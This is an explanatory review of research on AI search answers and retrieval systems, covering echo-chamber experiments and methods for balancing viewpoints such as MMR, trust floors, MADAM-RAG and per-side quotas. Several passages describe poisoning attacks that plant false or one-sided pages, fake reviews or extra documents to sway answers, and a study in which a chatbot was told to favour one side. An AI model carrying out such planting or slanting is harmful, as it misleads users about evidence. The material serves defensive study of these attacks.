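People kept exploring the site when it gave AI answers. Searches per reader rose by 29%, and the share of searches followed directly by another search rose from 10% to 22%. Readers opened a cited article after 14% of searches, compared with 1% in Pew's data, perhaps because people who search a newspaper's site have usually come to read articles. Article reading per search fell by 18%, but because people searched more, article reading per reader rose by 6%.

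Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than Pew's comparison. The newspaper did not disclose exactly how it assigned readers, and the groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for those differences hardly changed the results.

The main limit is that every article in the archive came from the same publisher. A reader can move from immigration to severe storms and still get everything from one newsroom, so the experiment measures the range of topics and cannot show whether AI answers widen or narrow the range of sources. Ranking by a site's reputation also could not have favored one article over another. A count of topics would miss differences within a topic, since two readers who both see an answer about immigration may get different facts or opposing arguments.

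### Do people ask more one-sided questions in a chat?

People tend to type keywords into a search engine and whole sentences into a chatbot, and sentences leave more room for opinion. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether people therefore ask chatbots more one-sided questions. They asked 115 Americans to research a disputed issue, such as universal health care or student debt relief, and write a short essay. Forty people used a search engine, 38 used a GPT-4 chatbot, and 37 used the same chatbot with links to its sources. For each issue, all three systems drew on the same 47 articles, with roughly equal numbers for and against.

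The researchers subtracted the percentage of each person's queries that went against the person's existing view from the percentage that fitted it. The average difference was 1.5 points for the search engine, 15.0 for the chatbot and 16.2 for the chatbot with links. Showing sources made no difference. The gaps between search and the chatbots were 0.76 and 0.60 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is medium to large. People asked only three or four questions each, so the gap is about half a question per person.

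Essays in all three groups favoured the writer's own side by about 35 points, so the more one-sided questions did not lead to more one-sided essays. Search users were also selective, but in what they read, opening an average of 4.5 articles on their own side and 3.3 on the other. The chatbots did affect how people judged new articles afterwards. All three groups agreed more with an article on their own side than with an opposing one, but the gap was 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale for chatbot users and 0.8 for search users.

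In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues slanted the chatbot. It retrieved only neutral articles and articles from one side, and they instructed it to favor that side. They compared 148 new participants with the 75 who had used the neutral chatbots.

| Average lean towards the user's existing view | Chatbot agrees with user | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot disagrees with user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 42.9 points | 15.6 points | 12.3 points |
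| Essays | 51.7 points | 34.8 points | 15.6 points |

A chatbot that agreed with users increased the lean of their questions by 27 points, about twice as much as switching from search to a neutral chatbot did. The lean of their essays differed by 36 points between the chatbot that agreed with them and one that challenged their views, though the differences between each of these and the neutral chatbot were only marginally significant. Switching from search to chat had no effect on the essays. Balanced articles seem to have protected people from the effects of their own questions. The chatbot that challenged people's views made their essays more balanced, but not their questions.

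### How much does the wording matter?

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They first asked people to rate their beliefs on subjects such as caffeine, crime and bitcoin, and to write a search term for learning more. Depending on the subject, between 9% and 34% of the terms were slanted in one direction. The slant correlated weakly with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, so much of the slant is apparently unintentional.

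The researchers then randomly assigned people to opposite search terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". One group searched for the terms on Google. Another read answers that ChatGPT, then using GPT-3.5, had given to the same terms. The table shows how much beliefs differed afterwards between people given opposite terms, in standard deviations, for three of the subjects.

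| Subject | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |

ChatGPT's answers acknowledged the opposing view, but the wording of the question still had a medium-sized effect. Overall, ChatGPT was no more sensitive to wording than Google, though the effect was larger on one subject and much smaller on another. Newer models may handle leading questions differently.

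These figures overstate the effect of wording in everyday use because the researchers gave everyone a slanted phrase. In a more natural test, 751 people searched Google about caffeine, either in their own words or with the phrase "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own words, people whose beliefs differed by one point before searching differed by 0.64 points afterwards, on average. The balanced phrase lowered this to 0.55. The direction of the search term accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64 points, about 7%, so people mostly kept their beliefs for other reasons.

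Asking participants to consider the opposite search term before they searched reduced the gap in beliefs between the "benefits" and "risks" groups from 1.67 points to 0.87. In a small test with 130 people, a second search did not weaken the link between earlier and later beliefs.

Broader chatbot answers changed people's beliefs without any effort from the user. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot their own questions about how age affects mental abilities. Half used a version instructed to be as relevant and accurate as possible, and half used one instructed to give pros, cons and several perspectives. Both versions gave answers of about 250 words. People who got the broader answers had more positive beliefs afterward, by about 0.39 standard deviations (calculated from the published test statistic), and people rated both kinds of answer as equally useful and relevant. The study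 does not show that the new beliefs were more accurate.

### The user's slant and the system's

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested the effect of a slant introduced entirely by the system. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated health issues, with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw one had attitudes closer to its slant, by 0.25 standard deviations when it stressed benefits and 0.27 when it stressed harms. Summaries that stressed benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the issue or trusted AI more.

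This allows a rough comparison with the effects of wording.

| What differed | Difference in beliefs or attitudes (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Opposite wordings of a question to ChatGPT | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| AI summaries with opposite slants | about 0.52 |
| Broad or narrow chatbot answers to people's own questions | about 0.39 |

A slanted question and a slanted summary had almost the same effect, although the studies used different subjects and scales. In ordinary use, the system's slant probably matters more than the user's wording, because a slanted summary reaches even people who asked neutrally. Most people's own search terms did not lean either way, and a slanted question affects only the person who asks it.

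The two can also combine, because a leading question may change the answer itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models and found that their answers to health questions were most often correct when the question's wording agreed with the medical evidence and least often correct when it contradicted the evidence. The retrieved documents also affected the answers.

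None of these experiments tested the effect of turning a trust score on or off. Xu, Dash and colleagues' study of slanted summaries is the closest to a test of a safety rule that removes one side of a debate, and it suggests a small to medium effect on attitudes after people read a single page. But the study compared one-sided summaries with no summary, and a comparison with two-sided summaries might give a different figure.

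### What people do not think to ask

People could make up for a narrow answer by searching again, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Aral and colleagues cite two randomised experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people spent on a task and reduced the number of queries, with similar accuracy when the model was right. But readers of The Washington Post searched more, probably because reading news has no end point, unlike a task with one answer.

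Further searches widen the range only if people think of something new to ask. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people looked for live events with a chatbot, with ordinary filters, or with both. Those who had only the chatbot took longer and rated the results lower, while those with both did about as well as those with filters alone. Filters show people what a catalogue contains, but with an empty chat box they have to describe events they already have in mind.

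A list of links can help in the same way the filters do. Someone who doesn't know that specialists dispute the ALT limit has no reason to ask a chatbot about it, but might notice a headline about the dispute while looking for something else.

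## Can a system keep out false sources and still show real disagreement?

What a system should show depends on the kind of question. "Where was Barack Obama born?" is a settled factual question. Public records show that he was born in Hawaii, so any page that gives his birthplace as Kenya is wrong. The evidence is unsettled on whether the usual ALT limit is low enough to catch early liver disease, and specialists interpret it differently. Whether a town should close its library to save money is a question of value. Residents can agree on what the library costs and how many people use it, and still disagree about closing it.

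A good answer gives one birthplace for Obama, both positions on the ALT limit with the evidence for each, and the main reasons for and against closing the library. An agreement filter, which drops documents that contradict the rest, works for the birthplace question but can hide the disagreement about ALT and the library. A rule that always shows two sides keeps that disagreement but also presents a false birthplace as a second view.

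Real searches often mix facts and opinions. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online seller who asks about shipping rates for small parcels. The question has an official answer, but a search that includes sellers' forums also returns complaints about price rises. Software that matches text by meaning can't tell the rate schedule from the complaints.

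### Consensus and false balance

The case for following expert consensus is strongest for settled questions. Most people can't check medical evidence themselves, and specialists who have read all of it are much more likely to be right than a random website. Giving both equal space misleads people about how strong the evidence is. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) calls this false balance and traces it to the journalistic habit of presenting both sides, which is reasonable for opinions and interpretations but not for facts that anyone can verify. One of its examples is a commentator who accepted that Obama was born in Hawaii but thought it fine for others to keep questioning it. It also cites research suggesting that a false claim can sway people even when a fact-check accompanies it.

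Google has warned that its effort to be neutral can treat unequal things as equal. Language models may resist at least one kind of pressure towards this false balance. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), three open models did not give falsely balanced answers when users expressed doubt about established science. But a model that resists a sceptical user can still give a misleading answer if half of the retrieved pages are wrong.

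Consensus can lag behind the evidence, which is the main objection to relying on it. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and a system that followed them would have left out the two Australian researchers who argued that bacteria were the usual cause. They were right, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Apparent consensus can also rest on a single source, as when ten hospital pages copy one guideline. These two problems justify keeping the specialist's article on ALT, as long as the answer also makes clear that most guidelines disagree with it. They don't justify keeping the page that gives Kenya as the answer, because the records are public and decades of new evidence have not changed the answer.

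### How much space should each side get?

For questions of value, the right mix of sources depends on what the system is for. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, describes what such systems should do under different theories of democracy. In the liberal model, people know best what they need, so a recommender should follow their interests and can give popular ideas more prominence, but should not deliberately exclude any opinion. In the participatory model, citizens take an active part in politics, so they need a fair picture of all the significant interests in society. In the deliberative model, they need to meet arguments that challenge their own. Helberger also touches on critical theories, which would favour marginalised voices.

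*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) turned these models into target distributions. Suppose 80% of the available articles support closing the library and 20% oppose it.

| Model | Aim | Ten results |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Serve the reader's own interests | Whatever mix the reader prefers |
| Participatory | Reflect opinion in society | 8 for, 2 against |
| Deliberative | Give each position an equal hearing | 5 for, 5 against |
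| Critical | Raise positions that get little attention | 2 for, 8 against |

For the last three, Vrijenhoek and colleagues measure how far a list is from its target:

distance = Σ p(o) × ln[p(o) ÷ q(o)]

Here p(o) is the target share of opinion o and q(o) its actual share. A list with eight articles for closure and two against has a distance of 0 from the participatory target, 0.22 from the deliberative one and 0.83 from the critical one. An auditor could therefore call the same list perfectly representative or badly skewed, depending on the target. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say no model is better than the others and leave the choice to each media company. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* objects that the debate has mostly ignored agonism, a strand of democratic theory that treats conflict as a lasting part of politics rather than a problem for rational discussion to resolve.

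Vrijenhoek and colleagues require balance across all recommendations taken together, not in each one. When the output is one AI answer instead of a news feed, an assistant could meet that standard by telling half its users to close the library and the other half to keep it open, and nobody would see both sides. The share of articles is also a poor target for a question like the ALT limit, because copying inflates the count and the quality of the evidence matters more than the number of people who repeat a claim.

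### Relevance without repetition

The best-known method for widening a set of results is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which dates from 1998. The software picks the most relevant page first. It then scores each remaining page by its relevance, minus a penalty for resembling a page already chosen:

score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to a chosen page

The setting λ ranges from 0 to 1 and determines how much relevance counts. Suppose the software has chosen page A, a government page with the usual ALT limit, and λ is 0.5. Page B is another government page, with a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity to A of 0.95. Page C is the specialist's blog post, with a relevance of 0.70 and a similarity to A of 0.30.

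B: 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.035

C: 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20

MMR picks C, although B is more relevant. B would win only if λ were above about 0.78.

MMR works here because the specialist's post uses different words from the government page. Agrawal and colleagues point out that when opposing sources use nearly the same words, MMR penalises a list that contains both.

MMR applies the same formula to every question, so nobody decides whether a question is contested. This can help a planted page. After four pages that say Obama was born in Hawaii, one that says he was born in Kenya may score well because it is different. Planting many similar pages helps much less, since each one lowers the scores of the others.

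#### Does variety cost accuracy?

Removing repetition seems to do little harm to accuracy, and adding different kinds of document can improve it. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 1,900 questions about invented events, so the models could not answer from memory. Each document alone was enough for GPT-4o to answer the question. The small models received one document, five exact copies, five paraphrases, or five documents of different genres, such as a news story, a blog and an encyclopedia entry. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

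| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 |

The improvement doesn't depend only on another document happening to state the answer in the exact words of the answer key. Ross and colleagues tested 252 questions for which no document did, and the 8B model's score still rose from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five genres, compared with 42.9% with five copies.

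All of these documents agreed, so the experiment tested variety of form, not of opinion. The gain was also smallest for the largest model, and current commercial models are far larger. But the result weakens the argument that filling an answer with near-identical official pages makes it more reliable. Schuster and colleagues found that repeated text can lead a model to favour a weaker source when documents conflict. A system therefore has good reason to remove copies, since they do little to improve a true answer that nobody disputes and can help a false one when sources conflict.

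Genre also affected accuracy when the models were given a single document. They answered 80.4% of questions correctly from encyclopedia entries but only 53.2% from social media posts, even though both contained the answer. A patient's post may contribute less to an answer partly because models are worse at extracting information from it.

### A minimum standard or a weight throughout?

MMR needs some protection against unreliable pages. One option is to set a reliability floor, removing every page below a minimum standard and then choosing among the rest without considering trust. The alternative is to weight pages by trust throughout the calculation, as a source prior does.

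Suppose the search for ALT also returns page D, an AI-written page that sells a liver detox, and page E, a news report that repeats the usual limit. The trust weights below come from Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, and the other numbers are invented. The floor is 0.40. For the last column, the software multiplies each page's relevance by its trust weight before calculating the MMR score.

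| Page | Trust | Relevance | Similarity to A | MMR alone | Floor, then MMR | Trust weight in MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, government | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.95 | −0.035 | −0.035 | −0.079 |
| C, specialist's blog | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| D, detox seller | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.26 | removed | 0.008 |
| E, news report | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.040 |

MMR alone picks the detox seller because that page is least similar to a government page. The trust weight prevents this, but it also ranks the news report above the specialist, so the reader sees the same usual limit twice. The floor removes the seller and leaves the specialist in first place.

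A floor on trust scores is better for viewpoint diversity because sources that meet it aren't ranked lower for being less prestigious than a government. It is also cruder, because it excludes a page with a trust score of 0.39 but ranks one with 0.41 on equal terms with a ministry of health.

Both rules depend on correct labels. If the detox seller's page is mislabeled as an ordinary blog, its trust weight rises to 0.50. It then clears the floor with its score of 0.26, and it also wins under the trust weight, with 0.08. An attacker can get past a floor based on site type by publishing on a more trusted type of site. A floor based on the page itself, such as one requiring a named author and checkable references, would be harder to get past but would take much more work to apply.

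Neither rule includes a judgement about whether the question is contested. But whoever sets the floor decides which sources can appear, and a high floor can leave only one side of the debate. A floor of 0.60, for example, would remove the blog post before diversification began.

### An agent for each document

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes MADAM-RAG, a system meant to separate valid answers from false ones through debate. It gives each document to a separate agent, a copy of the same language model that sees only that document and answers the question. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers, writes a combined one and explains it. The agents read this and can change or defend their answers. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer.

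In their example, someone asks for Michael Jordan's year of birth. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, and another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name. A planted document gives 1998. A good answer includes 1963 and 1956, says which man each year belongs to, and leaves out 1998. The separate agents matter because a model that reads everything at once can overlook the professor if most of the documents are about basketball.

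Wang and colleagues built a test called RAMDocs from 500 such questions. The average question has 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents, of which 1.7 are false or irrelevant. A system gets credit only if it gives every valid answer and none of the false ones. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each system got credit. Astute RAG, an earlier method, groups the documents and the model's own knowledge by agreement, then answers from the group it rates most reliable.

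| Model | All documents in one prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG scored highest with every model, but it beat a plain prompt by only 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points and still failed on about two thirds of questions or more. It can also need about 20 model calls for an average question, instead of one. The gains were larger in tests that isolated a single problem. With Llama 3.3, the score rose from 27.3% to 43.1% in a test with false documents and one right answer.

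Another test, AmbigDocs, contained only questions with several valid answers. On this test, GPT-4o-mini scored 51.5% with a plain prompt, 63.0% with MADAM-RAG and 15.0% with Astute RAG. Because the test measures the loss of valid answers, these results are good evidence that choosing one group of documents that agree can cause it.

MADAM-RAG's score also changed less than the plain prompt's when one valid answer had more supporting documents than the other. Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two valid answers, kept one document for one answer, and raised the number for the other from one to three. The plain prompt's score fell by up to 8%, as the better-supported answer displaced the other. Adding up to three false documents lowered every method's score, with drops of 46% for the plain prompt and Astute RAG.

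The aggregator made answers more precise but slightly less complete. Wang and colleagues defend this, arguing that a false answer can do more harm than a missing one. That is sensible for a question about someone's birth year, but on a disputed medical or political question, the same caution could remove the minority position.

RAMDocs doesn't test such questions. The two birth years stop conflicting once the reader knows they belong to different men, whereas specialists who disagree about the ALT limit are talking about the same enzyme. The aggregator judges whether a conflict is legitimate using only the agents' output and what the model learned in training. An attacker could exploit this by planting a page that gives 1998 as the birth year of a third Michael Jordan, perhaps a chess player, because the system is supposed to keep answers about different people. Each document also gets its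 own agent regardless of its source, so an attacker who plants five pages gets five agents.

#### Later results

Newer work on RAMDocs suggests that the elaborate part of the method may not be worthwhile. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models rate each document's relevance from 0 to 5 and then answer from the five highest-rated documents. This helped slightly overall, but no model scored above 22.8% on RAMDocs. Repeating the ratings brought no reliable further gain, and neither did adding assessors that checked documents for consistency and favoured claims with majority support. A system that favours the majority in this way risks losing minority positions without a clear gain in accuracy.

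Lee and colleagues also found that selection matters most when the model can read only a few documents. On CONFLICTS, a test with contradictory web pages, choosing documents by relevance raised Llama 3.1 70B's score by 11.4 points when three documents fitted and by 2.1 points when ten did. A provider can therefore depend less on good selection if it lets the model read more pages.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) tested newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on RAMDocs. When a model judged the whole set directly to remove contradictory evidence, it tended to remove too much. Locating the conflicts step by step kept more of the useful material.

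Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *X-MADAM-RAG*, adapted the method to conflicts between Chinese and English documents. The software extracts an answer from each document. If the answers are identical, it gives that answer, and if they differ, it reports a conflict. It scored 96.7% on documents with a fixed wording such as "the answer is", but 30.0% on more naturally worded ones, where a plain prompt scored 65.0%. The software failed at extracting the answers, which a better model could fix, as Kang and colleagues used only one small model.

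The rule treats a question as contested whenever two documents give different answers, so anyone who publishes one false page can get a settled question reported as contested. A better model would not fix this. In this test, reporting the conflict counts as success even though one of the answers is false. Reporting a conflict over Obama's birthplace, for example, would be false balance.

### A quota for each side

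Checking facts doesn't help when the planted documents are true. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. They added documents whose claims had real sources but favored only one side. Two people checked a sample of 252 and judged every one to be supported and one-sided.

At the highest dose, planted documents made up about 19% of the debate documents on a topic. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each answer from five documents, and a separate model labelled the answer as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1). The stance score is the average over all questions. The table shows the stance scores for different ways of choosing the five documents.

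| How the software chose five documents | Planted documents were for | Planted documents were against |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Random choice from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| MMR | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Two for, two against, one neutral | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| The same quota, with a warning to the model | +0.024 | +0.019 |
| Most relevant, with the warning | +0.256 | −0.291 |

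The model was warned that its documents might be unbalanced and told to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides. The warning alone helped little because it couldn't supply arguments missing from the documents. Most of the improvement came from the quota. It was clearly better than MMR when the planted documents argued the "against" side, but the difference was within the range of chance when they argued the "for" side.

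MMR let in fewer planted documents than the quota did, an average of 1.05 out of five compared with 1.18 when the planted documents argued in favor. The quota still produced more balanced answers because it also included documents from the other side. On a contested question, a system may therefore do better by making sure opposing views are present than by trying to identify every planted document.

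The quota and the warning together also moved the answers of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and Llama 4 Maverick back towards balance. When no documents were planted, they raised the rating for coverage of arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of five and left accuracy almost unchanged. A small model did the labelling in about 1.5% of the time it took to write the answer, which is fast enough for a commercial product.

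The stance score is averaged over many questions, so a system could score near zero if half its answers favored one side and half favored the other. The coverage rating is better evidence that individual answers improved.

Yang and colleagues decided in advance that all 210 questions were contested, and the software applies the quota to every question it receives. If it can't find two documents for each side among the top 20, it keeps looking down to rank 50. On a policy debate, this helps recover a neglected position. If someone asked whether lemons cure cancer, the software would look for two pages claiming that they do and give them as many places as the two claiming that they don't. A planted page is most likely to be shown on such a question, because few other pages compete for the places reserved for the false side.

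### Matching the spread of opinion

Agrawal and colleagues, who work at Amazon, want answers to represent opinions in proportion to how common they are. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more evidence can remove, such as not knowing the US corporate tax rate. Aleatoric uncertainty, as they use the term, is real variation among people, such as what small business owners think of tax policy. With more documents, a system should get closer to a single answer about the tax rate, but it should describe the disagreement about tax policy more accurately rather than resolve it. Only one of the 36 tests of retrieval systems they reviewed dealt with summarising opinions.

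Opinion-Aware RAG uses a language model to split each post or review by subject before anyone searches it, so a hotel review about the pool and the staff becomes two documents. The model labels each document with the opinion expressed, how strong it is and what is known about the author. Searches can then match these labels as well as the text.

To measure success, the researchers score each opinion from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive). They compare the retrieved opinions with the whole collection using the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution of scores into the other. Suppose half the reviews of a hotel pool score +20 and half −20, but 80% of the retrieved ones score +20. Matching the whole collection would mean moving 30% of the retrieved reviews by 40 points, so the distance is 0.3 × 40 = 12.

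| Collection | Ordinary retrieval | Opinion-Aware RAG | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller forums | 8.87 | 7.24 | 18% |
| Hotel in Las Vegas | 15.31 | 9.17 | 40% |
| Hotel in Bangkok | 19.15 | 14.54 | 24% |
| Hotel in Honolulu | 12.88 | 6.75 | 48% |

The retrieved opinions were 18% to 48% closer to those in the collection, but the distances were still substantial. Five of the researchers' colleagues compared 48 pairs of answers about the seller forums without knowing which system wrote each answer, and preferred those from Opinion-Aware RAG 79.2% of the time.

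These results come from 105 questions about one company's seller forums and three hotels, all in English. The researchers chose subjects on which opinion was clearly mixed, which they acknowledge may overstate the benefit. Part of the gain came from splitting the documents by subject. With one of the labelling models, splitting alone produced a wider spread of sentiment than the full system.

Sentiment is also a rough substitute for a position. One resident may be furious that the library is closing and another that it has stayed open so long, and both would score −30. A system could match the spread of sentiment scores exactly and still omit one side of the dispute.

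Agrawal and colleagues respond to the concern about fringe views by noting that proportional representation gives rare opinions little space. This works only if nobody has manipulated the collection. Suppose a hotel has 60 favourable reviews and 40 unfavourable ones, and a competitor adds 50 fake unfavourable reviews. The share of favourable reviews falls from 60% to 40%, and a system that reproduces the collection faithfully will report that most guests disliked the hotel. Because the attacker has changed the distribution the system tries to match, a smaller Wasserstein distance would make the answer worse. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a collection can be a biased sample even without an attack, since people who post on a forum are seldom typical.

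### Who decides that a question is contested?

The hardest decision is which disagreements to show, and these methods leave it to something else. Yang and colleagues took their topics from a public list of controversies, Agrawal and colleagues measured how mixed the sentiment was, and MADAM-RAG relies on the aggregator. In commercial products, the model's training may also affect the decision. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) tested models instructed to answer yes or no. They mostly complied, but on abortion and LGBT rights they tended to give a balanced answer instead. The paper suggests that developers can hard-code this behaviour, although the answers alone can't show whether they did. If so, a company's unpublished list of sensitive subjects determines which disagreements people see.

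Counting contradictory pages is the easiest way to automate the decision, but it is also the easiest method to attack. Someone can plant a few pages to make a settled question look disputed, or publish many copies of one page to hide a real dispute. Counting only pages with independent evidence would resist both attacks, but software would have to trace where each claim came from.

If most questions are settled, even a good classifier would label many of them as contested. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions are contested and the classifier is right 90% of the time on both kinds. It would find 45 of the contested questions but also flag 95 of the 950 settled ones. About two thirds of the questions given two-sided treatment (95 of 140) would then have only one right answer.

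Applying a reliability floor first, and letting the quota leave places empty, can limit the damage. If a question about lemons and cancer is wrongly flagged as disputed, the system finds no acceptable page for the false side, and the answer correctly stays one-sided. For the ALT limit, the specialist's article passes the floor and appears alongside the hospital pages it disagrees with. The floor has to be low enough to admit a qualified dissenter's blog but strict enough to exclude a detox seller who writes in the same style.
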